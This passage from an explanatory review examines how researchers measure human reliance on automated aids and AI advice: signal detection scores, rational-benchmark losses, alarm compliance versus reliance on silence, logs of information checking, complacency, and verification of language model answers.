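Measuring sensitivity takes many trials. B's score is based on 34 disagreements, and its margin of error runs from about 0.1 to 2.0. The formula gives an infinite value if a person accepts all the right advice or rejects all the wrong advice, which can easily happen with three or four trials of each kind.

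The theory also assumes bell curves, and the shared data violate that assumption. A review is either short or not, so the clue doesn't produce a smooth range of impressions. The policy that scores 86 has a hit rate of 20/22 and a false alarm rate of 4/12, which gives a sensitivity of 1.8. B's switches are consistent with using the same clue, yet B's sensitivity is only 1.0. The theory therefore implies that B could get at most about 82.6 answers right by switching more readily, but the clue would allow 86.

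### How well do people discriminate?

Berger and colleagues applied signal detection to ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. This gives a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and were reluctant to switch. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, while people's final answers were right in about 52%.

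Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer independently, and a second person who hasn't seen the advice settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They attribute the weaker results of AI advice both to people's poor ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to too little reliance.

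Their averages suggest that the problem was mostly too little reliance. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a bias of −0.3. The second person was hardly better at telling when the AI was right than people who received advice, but was much more willing to side with the AI. The comparison is rough because it combines ten very different tasks.

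### Fake hotel reviews and law school questions

In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI was right 87.0%. People who had the AI's help were right 74.6%. Lai and Tan concluded that more information from the AI improved decisions.

Guo and colleagues found that almost every group would have done better by always following the AI. Even the rational benchmark was only slightly better than this, because people who are barely better than a coin toss have little to add. They concluded that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and an AI together can outperform either alone. Berger and colleagues similarly found, from the same data, that people were poor at telling good advice from bad, but that simply accepting more advice would have removed most of the shortfall.

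People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI's judgment was better than their own. It is hard to see how an overall figure could do this, since it is the same for every review.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would have more to contribute. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In every condition, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's stated confidence did not reliably improve accuracy further. Explanations often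 raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which the researchers saw as a sign of over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT questions and confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would. The resulting reliance loss was minor in every condition, and the discrimination loss was far larger. People accepted roughly the right amount of advice but on the wrong questions. Lowering their general trust in the AI would therefore have hardly helped, and Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

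Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in the book reviews from that experiment. People were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's bias was already close to neutral. Advised people could have matched the accuracy of the procedure with a second person only if their discrimination had improved greatly.

### What the benchmark assumes people could know

The size of the discrimination loss depends on the information that researchers give the rational decision-maker. The table shows three choices for the shared data:

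| What the rational decision-maker knows | Best score | Best score with 17 switches | A's discrimination loss | B's discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how accurate each party is on disagreements | 80 | 75 | 0 | −6 |
| Also how each does on short and longer reviews | 86 | 81.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Who is right on each review | 92 | 87 | 12 | 6 |

In the top row, A discriminates as well as anyone could, and B's loss is negative because B used information the researchers had left out. In the bottom row, even B discriminates badly, because the rational decision-maker knows the correct answers. People are then being graded by outcome again instead of by strategy.

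Researchers can end up in the bottom row by accident. Each hotel review or LSAT question is different, so researchers can't tell from the data how often an AI is right on questions exactly like it. If they treat the observed result for each question as the probability that the AI is right, they overfit the benchmark, which means they count chance results as something a person could have predicted.

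Guo and colleagues treat this overfitted score as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, calculate the best policy for each group, and use separate data to check that the policy still works. They use the upper limit for their main results, which tends to exaggerate discrimination loss. But in the LSAT experiment, discrimination loss was the main problem even with the lower limit, so overfitting probably doesn't explain that finding.

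A person can also miss the benchmark because they lack information. The rational decision-maker knows that the aid is unreliable on short reviews, but A may never have had the feedback needed to learn this. Discrimination loss measures how much better someone could do with that knowledge, and does not show that they reasoned badly. Guo and colleagues add that this loss may come from misjudging the aid or oneself, and that their method can't distinguish the two.

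### Missing initial answers

Both methods require knowing what people thought before they saw the advice. In the LSAT experiment, participants saw the question and the AI's answer together, so Guo and colleagues model the initial answer as a draw from the answers that people give to the same question. Some of the answers they count as following the AI may reflect the participant's own opinion.

Berger and colleagues faced the same problem in four of their ten data sets and estimated switching by comparing people who had advice with people who did not. When an estimate was above 100% or below zero, they set it to zero. Setting the high values to zero makes people look more reluctant to switch than they were.

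Even a recorded initial answer doesn't show everything a person knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats people's unaided decisions as an approximate summary of the information they use. But someone who answers "fake" may be confident or guessing, and because they know which, they can sometimes choose better than a rational decision-maker who sees only the answer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of every available signal, as well as the value of the decisions, to find information that the person or the AI has not used.

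Guo and colleagues' method also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the aid's. It does not cover a doctor who settles on a third diagnosis or someone who shifts their estimate partway toward the aid's.

### Stakes and the cost of checking

So far every right answer has counted equally. In medicine, missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Suppose a doctor diagnoses cancer and an aid says there is none, and the aid is right in 20 of 24 such disagreements. If wrongly dropping the diagnosis is ten times as harmful as wrongly keeping it, the doctor should keep it, because a 17% chance of the greater harm outweighs an 83% chance of the smaller one. The framework can account for this if researchers set the payoffs to reflect the two harms, but a benchmark that counts only right answers would score the doctor's caution as under-reliance.

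The payoffs that Guo and colleagues use also leave out the time and effort of checking. If B has to look for a clue on all 34 disagreements, B gets 6 more right answers than by always following the aid, or 0.18 per look. At the 12 cents per right answer that Schemmer and colleagues paid, each look is worth about 2 cents. If each look takes more than about 8 seconds, someone who values their time at $10 an hour would be sensible to stop looking and accept a lower score.

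Leaving out effort also hides one way explanations can help. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation cannot raise the benchmark, because it is derived from the case and the advice, and a rational decision-maker already makes full use of both. Real people may not have time to do that. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that claims a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check the claim only by solving the maze, but if the AI draws the route, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

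## How are responses to alarms and to their silence measured?

The aids discussed so far give an answer on every trial, but a smoke detector or collision alarm sounds only when it detects a problem. Its silence is also advice, because it implies that nothing is wrong. An alarm can therefore mislead people by sounding when there is no problem (a false alarm) or by staying silent when there is one (a miss).

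People may follow a warning system's alarms more than its silence, or the reverse. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a warning signal for a task that resembled controlling a production plant. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding even to warnings that carried no information. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, compliance with its alarms and reliance on its silence. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built this distinction into a general framework.

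*Compliance* means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, as when a driver brakes at a collision warning. *Alarm reliance* means acting as if all is well while the alarm is silent, as when a driver stops watching the car ahead because no warning has sounded. The breast-screening specialists showed alarm reliance when they wanted stronger signs of cancer wherever the program had placed no prompt.

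Alarm researchers use "reliance" only for the response to an alarm's silence, whereas studies of AI advice use it for following any output. A paper on alarms that reports "low reliance" may therefore describe people who respond to every alarm but also keep watching the gauges when no alarm sounds.

### How often are an alarm and its silence right?

Suppose an alarm monitors a machine for 1,000 periods of equal length, and the machine has a fault in 50 of them. The alarm sounds in 45 of the periods with a fault and in 95 of the periods without one.

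| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Alarm is silent | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Two numbers describe how far an operator can trust each kind of advice:

predictive value of an alarm = alarms with a fault / all alarms = 45 / 140 = 32%

predictive value of silence = silent periods without a fault / all silent periods = 855 / 860 = 99.4%

If an alarm detects 90% of faults and sounds in 10% of normal periods, about two thirds of its alarms will be false when there are 19 normal periods for every fault. If half the periods had a fault, 90% of its alarms would be correct. Laboratory experiments often include a fault on about half the trials, so their alarms can be right much more often than equally good alarms in real use. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite evidence that well over half the alarms may be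 false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions.

Designers can change both values by moving the threshold, which is the strength of evidence at which the alarm sounds. The table shows three thresholds for an alarm that is equally good at distinguishing faults from normal operation in each case:

| Threshold | Faults detected | Faults missed | False alarms | Predictive value of an alarm | Predictive value of silence |
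|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 98.9% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |
| Low | 48 | 2 | 198 | 20% | 99.7% |

A lower threshold makes silence more trustworthy and alarms less so. Designers usually choose a low one because they assume a missed fault is worse than a false alarm.

### What should each response depend on?

Suppose checking the machine takes $10 worth of an operator's time and always reveals any fault, while an unnoticed fault costs $1,000. A check is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is more than 10 / 1,000 = 1%. With the middle threshold, the chance is 32% after an alarm, so the operator should check. During silence it is 5 / 860 = 0.6%, so the operator should continue with other work. With the high threshold, the chance of a fault during silence is 1.1%, so checking is just barely worthwhile.

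Both decisions depend on the costs, but the decision after an alarm also depends on the predictive value of an alarm, and the decision during silence on the predictive value of silence. If the alarm still missed 5 faults but gave 300 false alarms instead of 95, an alarm would be right only 13% of the time, but the chance of a fault during silence would barely change, from 0.6% to 0.8%. The operator would have good reason to take alarms less seriously, but not to start watching the machine between them.

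Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, state a general rule based on Meyer's analysis. Compliance should depend on the predictive value of an alarm, not of silence, and alarm reliance should depend on the predictive value of silence, not of an alarm. Experiments can test whether people follow this rule.

### What do researchers record?

Compliance is the easier response to measure, because an alarm marks the moment at which someone should act. Researchers record how many alarms people respond to and how quickly. Alarm reliance is harder, since a person who trusts the silence does nothing in particular. Researchers therefore look for signs that the person is checking anyway:

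- how often the person looks at the raw data, such as the gauges that the alarm monitors
- how many missed faults the person detects, and how quickly
- how well the person performs a second task, on the assumption that checking the raw data takes attention away from it

Missed faults give the most direct evidence, because someone who depends completely on the alarm will not notice them. But the alarm with the middle threshold misses only 5 faults in 1,000 periods, whereas researchers can record checking during all 860 silent periods. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) used a simulation of a farm vehicle with a collision alarm. It treated key presses as signs that people were not relying on the alarm, and counted them separately when the alarm was sounding and when it was silent. The two counts showed different patterns depending on whether the alarm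 tended to give false alarms or to miss obstacles.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports several measures. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for the failures, and another had a perfect alarm. Over ten failures, a third group's alarm missed one and gave three false alarms, while a fourth group's missed three and gave one false alarm.

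| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges during routine flight | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Seconds from an alarm to the first look at the gauges when busy | – | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Ground targets found during routine flight | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges about as quickly after an alarm as pilots with a perfect alarm, but watched them more than three times as much during routine flight. They complied with the alarm without relying on its silence. Pilots who had mostly false alarms were slow to look when the alarm sounded. They also watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues had not expected this and attributed it to general distrust, but that alarm had also missed a failure, so some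 of the extra watching may have been justified.

The second task was a less reliable measure. Pilots without an alarm found the most targets, even though they had to watch the gauges unaided. However, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

### Do false alarms make people distrust silence?

A clearer test needs an alarm that gives false alarms but never misses a fault. If people still check for faults while it is silent, misses can't be the reason. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) built such an alarm for *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

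Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to work out its value and decide whether it was within a range that changed on every trial, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. A fault occurred on 40 of the 80 experimental trials, and a synthesized voice served as the alarm. One group had no alarm and the other three had alarms that differed in their errors:

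| | Perfect | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected / faults missed | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 8 / 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Predictive value of an alarm | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Predictive value of silence | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| True alarms on which people reported a fault | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms on which people reported a fault | – | 35% | – |
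| Silent trials without a fault on which people reported none | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Missed faults that people also failed to report | – | – | 5% |

False alarms reduced compliance, as the rule predicts. People whose alarm gave false alarms still reported 93% of the faults it detected, but took about four times as long as people with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the slower group read the gauge before responding. As the rule also predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. People whose alarm missed faults found almost all of the missed faults on their own.

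To measure reliance on the alarm's silence, the researchers recorded joystick errors only from the start of each trial until the first fault or alarm. A false alarm interrupts the joystick task, and the resulting errors could otherwise be mistaken for distrust of silence. The average error was 182 in the group whose alarm missed faults, 243 in the group with false alarms, and between 98 and 131 in the other two groups. People with false alarms seem to have watched the gauge even though their alarm had never missed a fault. The researchers conclude that false alarms reduce both reliance on silence and response to alarms, while misses reduce only reliance on silence.

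Dixon and Wickens had found a similar pattern in an earlier drone simulation. Misses affected only reliance, the response to silence, while false alarms seemed to affect responses to both silence and alarms. But participants in such simulations encountered only two or three errors of the more frequent kind, and the second task was not sensitive enough to settle the question.

The later experiment gives stronger evidence, but only on one measure, joystick errors. These errors suggest that people whose alarm gave false alarms relied less on its silence, yet they accepted true silence almost as often as people with a perfect alarm (92% and 93%). Each group had at most eight people.

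Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations for these errors. Frequent alarms may distract people. False alarms may also damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. Or people may look at the gauge during silence to judge the next alarm more quickly. If the third explanation is right, the joystick errors don't show distrust of silence. Checking the gauge early can also be sensible when almost half the alarms are false, since it prepares the person for a decision that the alarm alone cannot settle. The rule that the two responses should be independent ignores this benefit because it treats each decision separately.

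The rule also assumes that people know both predictive values. Someone who knows only that an alarm is often wrong may reasonably suspect that its sensor is poor and also misses faults. Participants in this experiment knew which kind of error to expect, but may not have known that the other kind would never occur.

### A lower threshold with fewer misses

Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite effect on a second task. Student pilots performed a joystick task while they watched a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. In the first experiment, 12 pilots used an alarm that produced as many false alarms as misses. In the second, 12 other pilots used an alarm with a lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss. The average joystick error was 274 in the first group and 245 in the second, so the second group seemed to rely more on the alarm's silence even though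 it received more false alarms.

The two findings may be compatible. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, silence was already always correct, so adding false alarms could only do harm. Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alarm threshold, as a designer would, which increased false alarms but reduced misses. The predictive value of silence rose from 71% to more than 80%, while that of an alarm fell from 78% to about 70%. The pilots therefore had good reason to rely more on silence, which may have outweighed any harm from the false alarms.

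Wickens and Colcombe also measured reliance on the alarm by how long pilots took to respond to conflicts it had missed. A long delay suggests that a pilot was waiting for the alarm, although it may also mean that the conflict was hard to see. By this measure too, pilots with a simple on-off alarm relied more on its silence at the lower threshold. The comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign pilots to the two thresholds.

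### Do people simply notice false alarms more?

Rice and McCarley reported in 2011 that false alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. Dixon and colleagues had found the same asymmetry. Rice and McCarley suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits and decided whether a 3 was among them. Before each image, either a red signal indicated a 3 or a green signal indicated none, so the "silence" was as visible as the alarm. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

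In two groups, the red signal was right 90% of the time, while the green signal was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the remaining two groups, the colours were swapped. The researchers measured how readily people reported a 3 after each colour and compared this with their answers in blocks without signals. That comparison has the same purpose as a re-ask control.

Compliance with the red signal hardly changed with the accuracy of the green one. But people used the green signal when the red one was right 95% of the time and gave it no detectable weight when the red one was right only 75% of the time, even though the green signal was still right 90% of the time. Each image was a separate problem, so looking ahead cannot explain the result, and neither can a difference in how visible the errors were.

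Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target than of reporting one that isn't there, so that any doubt about the system makes them reluctant to rely on its all-clear. The evidence that compliance is independent of the green signal's accuracy is weaker than the evidence that alarm reliance depends on the red signal's accuracy. Each group had only 15 people, and failing to find an effect in such small groups does not show that there was none.

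Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students do a similar task with signals. Students gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and could give up 2 points to check an image again. Some read that they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue.

People checked more often after a signal that there was no target than after a signal that there was one, even when both signals were right 80% of the time. This supports the idea that they were afraid of missing a target. The scoring doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of mistake lost them the same number of points.

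In the cancer version, people whose system gave many false alarms often checked after both signals. In the tissue version, people with the same system checked much less. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that false alarms undermine trust in silence mainly when the stakes seem high. But the results did not reliably show that the effect of risk on responses to the two signals differed between systems, so the pattern needs another test.

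### What does a single agreement score hide?

A researcher could ignore the distinction and calculate one agreement rate for alarms and silence together. With the middle threshold, three invented operators show what this would miss:

| Operator | After an alarm | During silence | Agreement rate | Faults left unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Acts on all 140 alarms | Never checks | 100% | 5 |
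| D | Acts on all 140 alarms | Checks and finds the 5 missed faults | 99.5% | 0 |
| E | Ignores 5 true alarms and acts on the other 135 | Never checks | 99.5% | 10 |

C relies on silence completely and D finds every fault that the alarm misses, but their agreement rates differ by only half a percentage point. D and E have the same rate, although D leaves no faults unnoticed and E leaves ten. The alarm is silent in 86% of the periods, and silence is nearly always right, so almost everyone agrees with it almost all the time. The few periods that could reveal overreliance on silence hardly affect the overall agreement rate.

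Pooling responses to alarms and silence can also distort comparisons between alarms. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, people whose alarm missed faults acted on every alarm and disagreed with the system only when it was silent. People with false alarms acted on about 67% of alarms. But the response rates imply that the first group agreed with the system on about 53% of all trials and the second on about 70%, so the pooled rate makes the first group look less willing to follow its alarm.

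Researchers can avoid both problems by giving responses to alarms and to silence their own scores, and by reporting faults the alarm missed separately from other silent periods. C then scores 0 out of 5 on missed faults, and D scores 5.

### When is ignoring an alarm reasonable?

Someone who ignores true alarms appears negligent, especially after an accident, but ignoring an unreliable alarm can be the better policy. Alarm researchers call it the "cry-wolf" effect when frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones.

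Suppose the operator can check the machine only by stopping it, which costs $300, and an unhandled fault still costs $1,000. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is more than 30%. With the middle threshold, an alarm is right 32% of the time, so the operator should stop the machine whenever it sounds. With the low threshold, an alarm is right 20% of the time. Stopping for all 246 alarms would cost $73,800 and prevent $48,000 in damage. An operator with no other information should therefore ignore every alarm, including the 48 true ones.

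The operator's apparent carelessness follows from how the aid works, as it did with the breast-screening specialists. The designer lowered the alarm threshold to catch three more faults, which made it reasonable for the operator to ignore every alarm.

Ignoring alarms is much harder to defend when checking is cheap. If a check costs $10, the operator should check every alarm at all three thresholds. People often check when they can. Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier studies in which people with unreliable alarms checked most of them. If a researcher records only whether someone acted on an alarm, a person who checked, found nothing and went back to work would be counted as having ignored it.

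Slow responses are just as ambiguous. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people whose system gave false alarms took more than a second longer to respond, but they probably spent that time reading the gauge. In the collision task, waiting could make a pilot's judgement more accurate, because a conflict becomes easier to predict as the aircraft approach each other. With the lower threshold, some of the pilots' responses were slower, but they detected conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe think the waiting partly explains this greater accuracy.

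## Did the person check the aid?

An operator who reads the gauges before accepting an aid's correct diagnosis submits the same answer as one who accepts it without looking, but only the first could have caught a mistake. Their answers may also match when the aid is wrong, because the operator who read the gauges may still have found the diagnosis convincing.

Errors can also be too rare to reveal who checks. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, about two thirds of 20-trial sessions will contain no error (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). In those sessions, someone who accepts everything unchecked gets every answer right and finishes sooner than someone who checks.

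Researchers therefore record what people do between seeing the advice and acting on it:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information sampling, the share of the relevant information that a person opens before accepting advice | They hide the data until the person clicks on it | People can open information without taking it in |
| Time to decision | They time the interval from the advice to the response | A long interval can have many causes |
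| Gaze on raw data | They use an eye tracker to measure how soon or how long a person looks | People can look at a gauge without noticing what it shows |
| Searches and source clicks after an AI answer | They log the person's browser | The log misses checks from memory or on another device |

None of these measures requires an initial answer, and all of them work on trials where the aid is right.

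### A simulated life-support system

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured information sampling with a method that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced in 2008. Participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which normally keeps the air breathable automatically. When a valve, sensor or another part occasionally fails, an alarm comes on, an automated aid displays a diagnosis, and the participant sends a repair order. If the order is wrong, the fault remains and the participant has to keep the system stable by hand.

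The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its data for ten seconds. This lets the computer log every reading the participant opens.

To score the checking, the researchers worked out which steps were necessary to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately complex ones three or four. The most complex required two readings and two interventions in the system, because two different faults would otherwise look alike. The score is

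information sampling = necessary steps taken before the repair order / all necessary steps

Someone who opens three of four necessary readings and then sends the order scores 0.75.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to identify every fault during a training session of four and a half hours. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 each had one of three aids. The simplest only gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The researchers told these 42 participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours before it gave a wrong diagnosis.

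While the aid was right, participants who had it chose the correct repair almost every time and seemed to check thoroughly, taking 93.5% of the necessary steps on average. The figure fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the most complex, mainly because participants whose aid carried out the repairs tended to skip the interventions.

When the diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid accepted it. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 would probably have found it on their own. But only 7 of the 18 had skipped any necessary steps, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

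### Which readings should count?

In an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, people checked much less. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that 23 students opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, and that 74% of them accepted a wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, the students who later caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who missed it had opened 49%. How thoroughly students checked correct diagnoses therefore helped to predict who would catch a wrong one, although the percentages imply that only six students caught it.

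The 60% in this experiment may not be comparable with the 93.5% in the later one. Bahner and colleagues measured the share of all relevant readings that a person opened, while the later figure counts only the necessary readings. Suppose six readings are relevant to a fault, but only three are needed to diagnose it. Someone who opens only those three scores 50% by the first method and 100% by the second.

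Manzey and colleagues calculated both scores. Over the session, participants opened fewer of the relevant readings, which suggests that they grew careless. But they continued to open nearly all the necessary ones, which suggests instead that they learned which readings they could safely skip.

People may also check one function of an aid more than another. In the earlier experiment, half of the students had training that included faults the aid gave no alarm for. They later looked at the system more often than the other students did when no alarm was sounding, but they checked diagnoses no more thoroughly.

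### Looking without noticing

To find out why people accept a diagnosis after opening the readings that contradict it, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant answered questions about the readings. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

| What they had done | Participants |
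|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and still accepted the diagnosis | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report what they had seen remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. The actual flow was much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

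Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. Viewing times in the first experiment fit this explanation. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before.

Neither result proves that inattention caused the errors. Someone who notices a contradiction will stop to study it, so noticing the error may have caused the longer viewing times. The students also answered the questions after accepting the diagnosis, so they may have inferred the nitrogen flow from it. Or they may have paid attention but misread the flow because they expected it to be normal. Whatever the cause, these students had perfect sampling scores and still missed the error.

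The second experiment also shows why a trust questionnaire can't replace a log of what people checked. Some students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Their trust in it dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as it diagnosed more faults correctly. But they kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who hadn't seen an early mistake.

### Gaze and response times

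An eye tracker can record where people look without hiding any data from them. In their drone simulation, Wickens and colleagues measured how student pilots divided their gaze between the camera image, a map, the gauges and a message box. Pilots whose alarm erred mainly by missing failures looked at the gauges more during routine flight than even pilots with no alarm did.

The extra looking did not help them detect more failures. Every group detected all the failures during routine flight. When the pilots were busy inspecting targets, those whose alarm erred mainly by missing failures detected 58%, compared with 92% for pilots with no alarm. The gaze comparison covers only routine flight, so the pilots may have watched the gauges less closely when they were busy.

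Gaze can also help explain a slow response. Busy pilots whose alarm erred mainly by giving false alarms took 23.3 seconds to respond to a failure, while pilots with a perfect alarm took 4.8 seconds. The slower pilots may have ignored the alarm for a while or checked the gauges carefully before responding, and the eye-tracking data suggest they did both. They first looked at the gauges 11.5 seconds later than pilots with a perfect alarm, which leaves about 7 of the roughly 18 extra seconds for additional checking.

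This split is a rough estimate. Pilots with no alarm first looked at the gauges an average of 19 seconds after a failure, but responded after an average of 11.5 seconds. They couldn't respond before looking, so the two averages probably cover different sets of failures.

Response times are harder still to interpret without gaze data. In the first life-support experiment, participants whose aid carried out the repair took 21 seconds on average to order it, compared with 28 seconds for those with the other aids. Manzey and colleagues attribute the difference to less checking. But these participants only had to confirm the aid's plan, which may have saved a few seconds. Everyone also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, and either task could lengthen a response without any checking.

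Very short times are more informative than longer ones. If opening and reading two gauges takes at least four seconds, someone who accepts a diagnosis after two seconds cannot have checked both. Any time beyond the minimum may have gone into reading, hesitation or something else.

### How much checking is enough?

Researchers often call insufficient checking "complacency". In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. In their view, people are complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would. People who check more often than that are too sceptical and neglect their other work. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*,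 define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", which also assumes an optimal amount of monitoring.

For a single output, the calculation resembles the earlier one for alarms, except that a check may now fail to reveal an error. A check is worthwhile if

chance that the aid is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × cost of accepting the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes $1 worth of someone's time and reveals 80% of errors, and accepting an error costs $50. Checking is then worthwhile if the aid is wrong more than 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 2.5% of the time.

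| Aid's error rate | Errors that a check reveals | Expected saving per check | Gain or loss after paying for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
| 1% | 80% | $0.40 | −$0.60 |
| 5% | 30% | $0.75 | −$0.25 |

If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, someone who never checks will accept every error but still lose less overall than someone who always checks. As with the breast-screening specialists, accepting errors does not by itself prove complacency. The bottom row represents someone who opens the right information but often fails to notice what it shows. This person would do better either to check attentively or to stop checking.

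The calculation is hard to apply to the life-support experiments because participants did not know how often the aid was wrong. An aid that is wrong 15% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 18 diagnoses right in a row, so participants could not conclude from the aid's record that checking was unnecessary. The students also received €70 for completing the study, so an error has no obvious monetary value. Those who skipped necessary readings disobeyed an instruction to check, but they did not necessarily check less than was worthwhile.

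Some researchers have tried to calculate the best way to divide attention across a whole set of tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of doing so in a flight simulation where one task is automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of people with consistently reliable automation, though they became more efficient over time. The researchers concluded that complacency did not explain why these people had monitored the automation poorly.

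In that model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above, a more reliable aid needs less checking. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on how the researchers define the costs.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks competing for their attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Under those conditions, checking the automation takes time from other tasks, so checking less may be a sensible response to a heavy workload. To tell whether people check too little, researchers need an estimate of the optimal amount of checking.

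### Checking a language model's answers

Language models can hallucinate, which means they produce plausible statements that are false. A user who wants to check an answer can open a cited source, search the web or compare the answer with what they already know. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to chatbots and other systems that organisations provide to customers, patients and employees. They distinguish three things that studies often confuse:

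- scepticism, recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking
- verification, checking the answer against another source, which may or may not reveal an error
- reliance, letting the answer affect a decision

The distinction matters because the same amount of reliance can have different causes. Suppose two invented users, F and G, each receive 20 wrong answers from a chatbot:

| | F | G |
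|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the user doubts | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong answers that the user checks | 5 | 16 |
| Errors that the user finds | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that the user accepts | 15 | 15 |

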